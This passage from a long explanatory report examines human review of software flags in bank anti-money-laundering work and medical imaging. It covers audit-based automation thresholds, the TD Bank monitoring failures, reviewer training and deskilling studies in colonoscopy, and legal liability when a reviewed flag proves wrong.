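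Second reviews of closed alerts are far more productive than reviews of unflagged accounts. The hypothetical bank's reviewers closed 9,615 alerts, 120 of them on launderers, so one closed alert in 80 is a miss, compared with one in 9,900 unflagged accounts. A random sample of 1,000 closed alerts would include about 12 launderers. The second reviewer will probably recognise fewer than the usual 70% of them, because cases that the first reviewer dismissed may be harder than average. The first reviewer's decision and notes could sway the second, so it makes sense to hide them. A bank short of time should probably start with closed alerts, but reviewing them can't reveal launderers among the accounts that were never flagged.

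### Automating only while the audits support it

In the test of the three-way policy described earlier, software could approve or block payments only in bands of scores that random audits supported. Deng published the framework behind that rule in August 2026. In each period, its procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose cases for audit at random, each with the same probability.
2. Use only audits whose true outcome has had time to arrive.
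3. For each possible threshold, count the audits and errors in a time window chosen beforehand, and work out the average age of the evidence.
4. Calculate an upper limit on the error rate, add an allowance for change since the audits, and accept the threshold only if the sum is within the bank's limit.
5. Approve automatically up to the highest accepted threshold for approval, and block automatically from the lowest accepted threshold for blocking.
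6. If the two ranges overlap, switch automatic blocking off.
7. Send everything else to people, and count the audits as part of their workload.

One day of the test on online purchases shows how the calculation works. The bank allowed at most 2% fraud among automatic approvals. In one band, 6,643 audits had found 85 frauds (1.28%), and the upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.906%. This was below 2%, so with no allowance for change, the software could approve payments in that band. It approved 2,777 payments and left 490 to people, who also audited 308 of the approvals. Later data showed that 41 of the approved payments (1.48%) were fraudulent.

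The evidence was 15 days old on average. If the bank had added an allowance for the fraud rate rising by only 0.01 percentage points a day, the sum would have been 2.06%, and the software would have lost permission to approve cases in that band.

Deng proves that some such assumption is unavoidable. The proof compares two worlds with identical past audits, scores and payments. In one, every payment that the software approves today is legitimate, and in the other, every one is fraudulent, but today's outcomes aren't yet known in either. A procedure that uses only the available evidence must make the same decision in both worlds, so it can't guarantee today's error rate in either. The second world is extremely unlikely, but the available evidence doesn't rule it out. Someone therefore has to set a limit on how fast things can change, because the data alone can't provide one.

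In a simulation where the true error rate was slightly above the bank's limit, a bank that correctly allowed for change wrongly authorised automation at most 4% of the time. With half the necessary allowance, it did so up to 61% of the time, and with no allowance, almost always. Deng tried to estimate a suitable allowance from past audits, but the data were too sparse to give a useful figure.

| | Online purchases | Card payments | Blockchain transactions |
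|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by software, assuming no change | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Reviewed by people, including audits | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Audits of cases the software decided | 8.5% | 13.4% | 24.4% |
| Decided by software, allowing a rise of 1% of the limit per period | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| The same, allowing 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |

The first two rows add up to more than 100% because people also audit some of the cases the software decides. A period is a day for the online purchases, an hour for the card payments and a longer step for the blockchain data, so the columns don't show which field is easiest to automate.

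The high automation rates depend on assuming no change, which is hard to defend in fraud, where criminals adapt. The rates are also averages, and in at least one in 20 of the card-payment periods, people had to review everything. A simpler policy with a threshold fixed in advance needed people to review only 29.1% of card payments, and its fraud rate also stayed well below the limit. The framework's extra caution had no visible benefit there, though a bank could not have known that beforehand.

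Deng simulated the audits using public datasets that already labelled every transaction in the test. The simulation revealed a random selection of those labels after a delay. No analyst investigated the transactions, so the simulated audits were in effect free of mistakes. The blockchain test also left out every transaction whose true status was unknown, so it has its own selective labels problem. The results are useful for planning an audit scheme, but real audits would give a bank weaker evidence.

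### Why more auditing first saves time and then costs it

Deng also varied the audit rate for online purchases in a separate set of runs. Total workload was lowest when people audited 10% of cases. The two middle columns below are calculated from the totals.

| Audit rate | Cases left to people | Audits of automated cases | Total workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.2% | 3.8% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 14.7% | 8.5% | 23.2% |
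| 20% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 10.9% | 26.7% | 37.6% |

When few cases are audited, the upper limit on the error rate stays high, so the software is allowed to decide fewer cases. Doubling the audit rate from 5% to 10% adds 4.7 percentage points of auditing but removes 8.5 points of ordinary review. Doubling it again adds 9.1 points of auditing and removes only 2.8 points of review, because the software already decides most of the cases it can safely handle. The best rate depends on the data. For card payments, when outcomes were known without delay, an audit rate of 20% gave the lowest workload.

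### The payments TD Bank never monitored

All these checks fail if the bank draws its samples only from activity that its software monitors. The automated system at TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, failed to monitor 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value between January 2018 and April 2024. That was more than 14.6 billion transactions, worth over $18.3 trillion. These figures come from the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as part of its guilty plea in 2024.

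The excluded payments included domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries wages and bill payments, and most cheques and transfers between accounts at the bank. Many were low-risk, so the 92% is not a share of crimes missed. But three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank, and FinCEN found that the bank had failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions.

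In 2020, the bank added payments made through Zelle, a mobile payment service, to two existing monitoring rules. These flagged deposits above $10,000 or transfers above $9,000 within five days, but the bank capped a personal customer's Zelle payments at $10,000 in 30 days, so the rules could hardly ever raise an alert. The bank also tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 rules between 2018 and 2022, although an executive had told an oversight committee that it tested them for every rule.

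The bank filed no suspicious activity report on one of the networks until police contacted it in April 2022. By then the network's accounts had been open for over 13 months and had moved nearly $120 million.

The excluded payments never entered the monitoring system, so neither a sample from just below the thresholds nor a second review of closed alerts could have found them. Because 92% of transactions were unmonitored, a random sample of just three from the bank's full list would have included at least one unmonitored payment 99.9% of the time. Comparing the number of payments in the accounts with the number in the monitoring system would have been an even simpler way to expose the gap. Employees had proposed monitoring the clearing-house payments after a risk assessment in 2012, and another employee raised the gap in 2019 and 2020, but managers did not act on the proposals.

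## What skills reviewers need, and whether they lose them

Reviewers can correct the software only if they can judge a case without it. Curricula published in 2025 and 2026 are meant to protect that ability, but researchers have barely tested whether training does so. It is also unclear whether long use of software weakens the ability, and most of the evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera.

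### Six skills

| Skill | At a bank | In imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the case without the flag | Decide whether a takeaway's deposits fit its expected takings before looking at the risk score | Read a mammogram before switching on the marks |
| Knowing where the software fails | Remember that a rule for cash deposits can't detect a chain of transfers | Search hardest for the kinds of tumour that the software tends to score low |
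| Reasoning with base rates | Expect most alerts to be false, and ask how much this one adds | Want stronger evidence for a faint shadow when the scan has no flag |
| Seeking evidence against the flag | Ask for the invoice that would explain a large transfer | Check whether the marked spot looked the same two years ago |
| Recording reasons another person can check | Write down the expected takings, the deposits and the period | Note which mark was dismissed and what it appeared to be |
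| Overruling the machine under time pressure | Release a high-scoring instant payment before the hold expires | Recall a woman with a low score near the end of a long session |

Researchers have tested the first skill most, because every experiment in which people judge cases alone measures it. They have also measured failures of the last skill. For example, pathology experts gave an AI's estimates more weight when they had to hurry. These experiments show how well people perform, but not whether a course would help them improve.

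The case for the other skills rests mostly on arithmetic and ordinary good practice. In the British GEMINI study, senior readers looked for evidence against a flag by comparing new scans with old ones. This clearly helped them, but nobody in the study was learning the skill.

Some reviewers do get training in where the software fails. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes how the software's maker prepared the 22 readers in the British arbitration test, only one of whom had used AI before. They watched a 10-minute video and went through 100 cases that showed the software's decision, the true answer and the location of any cancer. But 100 cases contain few mistakes. If half of them showed cancer and the software caught 90% of those, a reader would see five missed cancers, too few to learn what kinds it misses. All the readers had the same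 training, so the study can't show whether it helped.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the closest thing to a test of training, a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled doctors who had trained in AI literacy. Untrained doctors might have done worse, so the trial doesn't show that the training was useless, but it is a good reason not to assume that a training certificate protects reviewers from being misled.

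### What the curricula ask for

In December 2025 the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published its position, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues. Under its six statements, doctors should be competent in ordinary endoscopy before they use AI. They should also understand AI's basic concepts, practise on approved systems, know the biases that affect people who work with AI, and not rely on it alone. Departments should track quality measures before, during and after they introduce it.

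Between 90% and 99% of the voters agreed with each statement. The statements are expert opinion, because too few prospective studies existed to grade the evidence formally. Mori and colleagues also found no study, in endoscopy or any other field, of training people to interact better with AI. The near-unanimous votes are therefore weak evidence that the curriculum works.

The curriculum's best feature is that it warns against two opposite mistakes, automation bias and algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to stop trusting a system after seeing it make an error. A course that taught only scepticism could make algorithm aversion more common, and screening panels already seem reluctant to act when only the algorithm has flagged a case.

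The nearest equivalent in radiology is a syllabus from four American societies, which Kitamura, Kline and colleagues published in October 2025 in *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications*. According to SIIM, the imaging informatics society that led the work, the syllabus sets separate competencies for people who use AI with patients, buy it, collaborate on it or develop it. That division makes sense because a hospital's buyer has to judge a validation study, while a radiologist has to judge the scan on the screen.

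In 2026 the American College of Radiology also approved what it calls a first-of-its-kind practice parameter for imaging AI. It covers choosing a tool, testing it before use, monitoring it afterwards and protecting patients' privacy, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, SIIM approve AI practice parameter, launch Assess-AI registry*. Most of this is work for a department, so a radiologist could work in one that follows all of it and still be poor at spotting the software's mistakes.

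Since 2021, Britain's radiology curriculum has expected trainees to be able to appraise AI, but Agarwal, Maroo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Radiology AI training and assessment* that the specialist examinations don't test this. They suggest adding cases that include AI interpretations, some of them wrong. This is probably the most useful proposal in these documents, because it would test whether a candidate can overrule the software.

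Most existing courses measure something easier than whether a doctor will reject an algorithm's wrong mark on a real scan. For example, residents (doctors training as specialists) at two New York programmes improved their scores on AI knowledge and skills by nearly 40% after a four-month course, according to Health Imaging's *Supplemental AI education during residency linked to key benefits*. A wider review, *Use of artificial intelligence in education and training of radiology*, found that objective tests of competence and long-term follow-up are uncommon.

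Banks have less guidance. The EU's AI Act, as Agarwal and colleagues describe it, requires organisations that deploy AI, including banks and hospitals, to make sure their staff understand it well enough. This duty is general, so each bank has to work out what an alert analyst needs to be able to do. None of the bank studies described earlier tested a training programme for reviewing alerts. A bank could adapt the examination idea by testing analysts on old cases with known outcomes, some with misleading scores.

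### The Polish colonoscopy study

Deskilling is the loss of a person's unaided ability after working with automated help. Colonoscopy is a good place to look for it because the software works live, putting a box around anything on the screen that looks like a polyp as the doctor draws the camera back through the bowel. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

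Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. A trial there switched the software on or off according to the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

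Doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference. If the software caused the drop, three months of part-time use seriously harmed the skills of very experienced doctors.

But more than the software changed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the software. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this gap potentially important and notes that it is unclear whether the later patients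 who had unaided examinations were chosen at random.

The examinations done with the software give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these patients, also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be chance. In a separate trial, the same software raised detection by about a fifth. If it did so here, doctors would have found adenomas in about 21% of these patients without it, close to the 22.4% they found in the unaided examinations. A change in the patients or the pace of work could therefore explain the whole drop, but so could a loss of skill that also affected the doctors when the software was on. The study can't separate these explanations.

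One centre also contributed much of the drop in detection. Its rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, and unusually high rates tend to fall on their own. At the other three centres combined, detection fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers called the study hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about it.

### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is a study planned in advance that followed 13 doctors before they had the software, while they used it and after it was removed. Seven of the doctors were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. Together, the 13 did 5,013 examinations between 2021 and 2025, and the main outcome was the share in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

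While the software was on, the inexperienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5%. The experienced doctors' rate went from 28.3% to 26.7%, which is no clear change. The table compares unaided work before and after the software was introduced. An odds ratio below 1 means that detection became less likely, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| | Polish study | Norwegian trial |
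|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Design | Past records, before and after | Planned trial, each doctor in three phases |
| When the later unaided work took place | While doctors still used the software on other days | After the software had gone |
| What counts as a detection | An adenoma of any size | A polyp of at least 5 mm, by the doctor's own estimate |
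| Experienced doctors | 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% to 27.2% |
| Their odds ratio | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Inexperienced doctors | None took part | 31.9% to 36.3% |
| Their odds ratio | – | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain mostly reflects who did the later examinations. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the last phase, and those three found fewer polyps than the others. The remaining four barely changed, going from 37.5% to 38.8%. Even that is hard to interpret, because their last phase came well over a year after their first. Beginners normally improve over that time, so ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling.

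For the experienced doctors, natural improvement is less of a worry than whether the trial was large enough. Pedersen and colleagues planned 688 examinations per phase in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35%. By the usual formula, that number is enough only if the two groups are combined, and each group alone has about a 50% chance. The experienced doctors did more than 1,000 examinations per phase, which gave the trial roughly a 90% chance of detecting a drop as large as Poland's, but only about a one in three chance of detecting a drop of 3 percentage points.

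### Reading the two studies together

The two results conflict less than the headlines suggest. Both confidence intervals include odds ratios from 0.76 to 0.89. For a doctor who starts at 28.4%, that means a fall of about 2 to 5 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the studies count different things, but the data don't establish that the effect was severe in Poland and absent in Norway.

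Timing could also explain the difference. The Polish doctors worked unaided between days with the software, when they may have missed having its boxes or paid less attention without them. The Norwegian doctors did their unaided work after the software was gone for good. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. A temporary lapse of attention is a much smaller problem than a lost skill, but it would still be a concern for a hospital if its software failed.

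The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the software while it was on. Some doctors in the trial found the software's sounds disturbing, and the experienced ones may not have paid it much attention. People who ignore an aid are unlikely to become dependent on it, so the trial is weaker evidence about doctors who do rely on such software.

Polyp size also matters. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which software raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma of 5 mm or less from 26.5% to 33.7%. If doctors leave small growths to the software and stop noticing them, the Norwegian measure would show little of that loss, because it only includes growths of at least 5 mm. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per examination stayed at 0.06. A loss of skill limited to small growths would fit both studies and do less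 harm than the 6-point drop implies, but neither study tested this directly.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years of using such software. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues object that the doctors may have improved over such a long period. On balance, a large and lasting loss of skill looks unlikely, but a small or temporary one remains quite possible. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for several months, then compare the two groups' unaided detection over the same weeks.

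These findings may not apply to other work. A colonoscopist must steer the camera, clear the view and notice polyps, whereas a radiologist gets a finished image and a bank analyst gets a file. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers (the staff who carry out ultrasound scans), found no direct evidence of deskilling in their field. None of the mammography or bank studies described earlier measured people's unaided skill before and after months of using software.

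### Keeping unaided skill, and checking it

Losing some unaided skill is not always bad. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, that people with a reliable tool naturally get less practice at the part of the job it does and give more attention to the rest. A doctor who spends less effort spotting polyps might, for example, expose more of the bowel wall to the camera. The loss becomes unsafe when the software fails and nobody can manage without it.

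That argument is reasonable, but it implies that aided work should improve, and the aided rate in Poland was no higher than the earlier unaided rate. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of work or simulation without it. Simulation avoids depriving patients of help that might have found a cancer.

It is hard to measure a decline in one person's skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in a single doctor, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations before the change and 820 after. The Polish doctors averaged 76 each over both periods. Detecting a decline is even harder in breast screening. The readers in the British arbitration test each read about 6,000 examinations a year, which would include about 36 cancers. A reader whose sensitivity fell from 80% to 70% would find about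 25 of them instead of 29, and nobody could distinguish that drop from chance.

A department can therefore monitor its reviewers as a group, but it needs test cases with known answers to judge an individual. Two test sessions with 100 cancers each would reveal a large decline in one reader, but probably not a small one. The planted files described earlier would serve the same purpose for bank analysts.

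### Learning without the easy cases

Beginners usually start with simple cases, which are the ones software is most likely to take over. At a bank where software clears the easiest 80 of every 100 alerts, a new analyst spends the first week on the 20 hardest. Radiology trainees face the same change. Agarwal and colleagues ask whether software that sorts X-rays will leave enough routine films for trainees to learn from, and whether the films that remain will distort their idea of what is normal.

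If software clears 64% of mammograms but almost none of those with cancer, the cancer rate among the remaining scans rises from 6 per 1,000 to nearly 17. A trainee who learned only from those scans would see cancer almost three times as often as in unsorted work. The normal scans among them would also be unusual, since the software couldn't clear them.

One remedy is to reserve some X-rays for trainees and not run AI on them, but those patients would lose whatever protection the software gives. Another option that Agarwal and colleagues discuss is to let only qualified radiologists see the software's output, so that trainees have to report every X-ray independently. This seems better, because the supervising radiologist can still use the software to check the trainee's report. Hospitals would need image systems that can hide the output from some users.

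Teaching cases can fill part of the gap. *Using AI to Increase Residents' Exposure to Important Pathologies* (McKee, 2024) describes how a language model at NYU Langone Health in New York sorts the conditions each resident has seen, and teachers then add selected cases. A later study of the method found that AI could identify gaps and suggest the conditions a resident still needed to see with more than 90% accuracy. Residents saw a wider range of disease without seeing fewer real patients, according to *Study Shows AI Tool Can Help Identify Training Gaps for Radiology Residents* (Imaging Technology News, 2026).

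That is a good use of software, but the reported gain is in what residents saw, not in how well they diagnosed it. The project also addresses nearly the opposite of the problem triage software could cause. Its residents saw plenty of routine cases and too few unusual ones, while a trainee working with triage software could see too few normal scans. A department could use the same record of past cases to detect that shortage if it counted normal scans as well as diseases.

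Training with software does not necessarily make people dependent on it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) compared three doctors in Kraków who trained with polyp-marking software to three who trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations after training, the software-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the other group. The software-trained doctors also seem to have spent about a minute longer looking, perhaps out of habit from the frequent alerts.

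This result is less certain than the 6,000 patients make it look, because the study compared only six doctors. They were not randomly assigned, so the more talented three may have happened to train with the software. Even if all three who trained with it had outperformed all three who didn't, that would happen by chance one time in 20. Still, the study makes it less likely that beginners who train with software never learn to work without it.

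However, it can't show what happens when beginners lose the easy cases. The trainees in Kraków, like those in Norway, still examined every patient from start to finish. The software only added boxes to their screen, whereas triage removes cases altogether.

None of the bank studies described earlier followed entry-level analysts while software took over the simple alerts, so they can't show whether new staff learn more slowly or less well. Losing practice on simple alerts might matter less in banks than in radiology, since experienced staff were no better than students at predicting convictions, despite years of alert work. But new analysts learn from simple alerts what an ordinary takeaway's account or a typical inheritance looks like, and without that experience they will find it harder to recognise a dishonest account.

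A bank could deal with this cheaply by sending new analysts a random sample of the alerts that software has cleared, without telling them which alerts those are. A senior colleague would have to check their answers, and the checked sample would also serve as a random audit of the software.

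## Who answers when a reviewed flag turns out wrong

The reviewer is usually the last person to have handled a case that went wrong, so blame tends to fall on them first. In banking, the law mostly shifts it to the institution and sometimes to senior managers, while in medicine it often stays with the doctor. Who is held responsible depends largely on which error occurred and what the records show.

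| Error | Who can answer for it at a bank | Who can answer for it in imaging | Records that would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right flag dismissed | The bank, and executives who caused or ignored the failure | The radiologist, and usually the employer | The reviewer's note, and what the screen showed at the time |
| A wrong flag acted on | The bank, though the law protects reports of suspicion | The doctor or hospital, if needless tests or treatment did harm | The evidence for the decision apart from the flag |
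| A real case never flagged | The bank, and whoever set the rules and thresholds | The radiologist who read the scan, or the hospital and software maker if nobody did | The software version, threshold tests and random audits |
| A flag left waiting | The bank, and managers who set staffing | The hospital | Time stamps, queue rules and requests for staff |

### A dismissed flag in a hospital

In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for negligence has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the injury, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. The test is what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the same circumstances, so missing a cancer is not negligent in itself. In the United States, a jury usually applies the test after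 hearing experts hired by each side. German judges rely heavily on an independent, court-appointed expert.

Software affects such cases mainly through the record it leaves. Once somebody has pointed out an abnormality on an image, even laypeople can see it, and they find it hard to excuse a radiologist who missed it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* discusses this as a form of hindsight bias. Without software, an expert points to the tumour long after the event, but software may have marked it on the day of the scan. Some hospitals store these marks permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*.

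The radiologist's best defence is a reason written down at the time, for example that the marked area had not changed since the last mammogram. Others can then check that reason against the earlier image. The software's score also matters, because a careful radiologist has less reason to act on a mark scored 10 out of 100 than on one scored 95.

The patient must also prove that the miss changed the outcome. That is fairly easy if a doctor gives a blood-thinning drug to someone with an undetected brain bleed. It is harder with a slow-growing breast cancer found at the next screening, because earlier detection might not have changed the treatment.

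A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence and can also be at fault for its own choices, such as buying unsuitable software. Radiologists disagree about who should be liable. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

Sweden and New Zealand compensate injured patients without requiring proof of fault, while Britain and the United States require it, according to El‐Sayed, Geelani and colleagues (2026) in *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*. Much of the best evidence on AI in breast screening comes from Sweden, where an injured patient has less need to blame a radiologist.

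### What mock jurors decided

Two American experiments tested how a flag affects jurors. In the first, 1,334 adults (2 Minute Medicine, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*) read about two lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, what it had found and whether participants learned its error rates. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports the results for the brain bleed.

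| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

When the radiologist contradicted a correct flag, the share siding with the patient rose by almost 20 percentage points. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, the radiologist got little or no protection from it. If the five groups were about equal in size, the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance, but the other two differences are too large for that.

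Telling people the AI's error rates helped the radiologist considerably. Michael Bernstein, the psychologist who led the study, thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right, and says they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. When a radiologist has dismissed a flag, the useful error rate is the share of flags that are wrong. A juror who hears only that the software catches 90% of cancers may think the radiologist ignored a nearly certain warning. For the illustrative screening software in the first section, about 94% of flags are false, and the jury should hear that too.

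The second experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the order of work matters. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged bleeding on a brain scan but the radiologist had seen none, and that the patient had then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. The radiologist had read the scan either once, with the AI's result on screen, or twice, first alone and then with the AI.

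After a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two readings. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 11 to 33 percentage points, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The experiment can't show whether participants were impressed by the second reading or by the independent first one. A third version, with two readings that both used the AI, would have distinguished between these explanations.

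In the experiment with altered mammogram grades described earlier, judging first barely reduced how often radiologists followed wrong advice. The tasks differ, but together the results suggest that judging first might protect radiologists in court much better than it protects patients. It also takes longer, and Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that the researchers want hospitals to weigh the extra time.

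Unlike jurors in a full trial, participants in both experiments read a short summary and didn't hear experts or argue with other jurors. They also judged only the radiologist, so the results can't show how much they would have blamed the hospital or the software maker.

Tacconelli and colleagues tested whether experts judge differently from laypeople. Their participants read about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on the dose. They rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table rearranges the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

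| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US laypeople | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| 1,358 German laypeople | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 5.3 |

In every comparison, the same treatment looked at least slightly more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. The American results repeat the pattern in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an experiment from 2020. The physicians' ratings suggest that replacing juries with medical experts would not remove the effect, although some differences are small enough to be due to chance. Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so a typical participant did not think rejecting the AI was unreasonable. Choosing a dose also differs from looking for a tumour, because a tumour is either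 on the image or not.

These findings give radiologists a reason to go along with flags. Suppose a radiologist dismisses 900 flagged mammograms, nine of which show cancer. A jury may hear about any of those nine, but it won't hear from the other 891 women, who avoided needless tests.

### A dismissed alert in a bank

US law puts the duty to report on the bank, which must file a suspicious activity report on transactions of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they involve certain crimes. "Reason to suspect" matters most for a closed alert, because a bank can break the rule even if nobody there was suspicious. If the takeaway's deposits were far above the takings listed in its file and an analyst closed the alert anyway, the bank arguably had reason to suspect. Closing the alert was sensible if the deposits matched the file, even if the owner later turned out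 to be a launderer.

The analyst's note would therefore be the main evidence. The manual for US bank examiners encourages such notes, but FinCEN and the bank regulators said in October 2025 that the law does not require banks to document a decision not to file. Skipping the notes saves time on thousands of harmless alerts, but it makes it harder for the bank to defend a decision that turns out wrong.

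US law also protects banks and their staff from civil suits over the suspicions they report, but a bank that fails to report can face large penalties. Officers and employees who willfully break the rules can be penalized personally.

Regulators can pursue compliance officers personally. In 2014 FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram. It said Haider had failed to cut off outlets despite clear signs that they were involved in fraud. Haider argued that the relevant duty fell only on companies, but a federal court let the case go ahead in 2016. He settled the next year for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters.

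In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, a former chief operational risk officer at U.S. Bank, $450,000 over the alert caps described earlier. His subordinates had warned him that capping alerts was dangerous. In both cases the penalty fell on an executive with power over the system rather than an analyst who had closed an alert. A compliance officer with less power is in a more awkward position, being responsible for the programme but perhaps not in control of its budget. A dated request for more investigators could be valuable evidence for that officer.

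### Acting on a wrong flag

A false alarm in breast screening usually leads to more tests, which are a reasonable precaution even if they find nothing. A woman could have a claim if a doctor performed a needless operation or did a biopsy badly, but she would have little chance of winning a lawsuit over the recall alone. Doctors therefore risk much more in court by dismissing a flag than by following it.

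When a bank closes an account because of a false alarm, the customer may immediately be unable to receive wages or pay rent, and may struggle to open another account. If the hypothetical bank closed every account it reported, about 64% of the closures would affect honest customers. The bank does not have to close these accounts, and analysts could reduce the harm by looking for an innocent explanation before recommending closure.

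Account closures are hard to challenge. American banks can generally close an account under their contract with the customer, and the law forbids them to reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report. The customer may never learn which deposits led to the closure, and so may never get the chance to explain them by producing an invoice.

Customers in the European Union have more protection on paper. Article 22 of its data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that other laws authorise, which can include fraud prevention. Under the first two, a person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Under the third, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards.

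A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had produced a score that a lender used when refusing a loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, the scoring company could say it had decided nothing, while the lender might not know how the score was calculated.

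The same reasoning could apply to a bank that closes accounts based on a risk score bought from a vendor. It fits ordinary alert review less well. Reviewers at the hypothetical bank dismiss more than nine in ten alerts, so the flag clearly does not decide the outcome. But if analysts confirmed nearly every flag even though most were wrong, the bank could hardly claim that the analysts were making the decisions.

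The European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), part of its 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, allows banks to use AI or other automated processes. It requires "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, or to tighten or relax checks on a customer. The reviewer's task is to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate. The customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, unless it concerns a report of suspicion.

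The regulation applies from 10 July 2027, according to Nonnemann's *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*. The relevant article of the regulation does not define "meaningful" or set a minimum time for a review. It also doesn't clearly cover software that closes an alert and leaves the account unchanged. The more natural reading is that the bank has made no decision about the relationship in that case, though one could call it a decision to keep the customer. If the bank has made no decision, European law will protect an honest customer flagged by software better than it protects the public when software wrongly closes an alert.

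### Cases the software never passed on

When a customer's account never produces an alert, the bank that chose the rules is responsible, not the analyst. TD Bank, for example, pleaded guilty over payments it didn't monitor.

Software that closes alerts automatically raises the same issue, because nobody looks at those cases either. The US Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to have internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing, but neither it nor the reporting rule requires a person to read each alert. In 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator called for independent validation, continued monitoring and comparison of a model's results with actual outcomes. In 2021 regulators said that this guidance did not have the force of law and did not prescribe one way of testing anti-money-laundering software.

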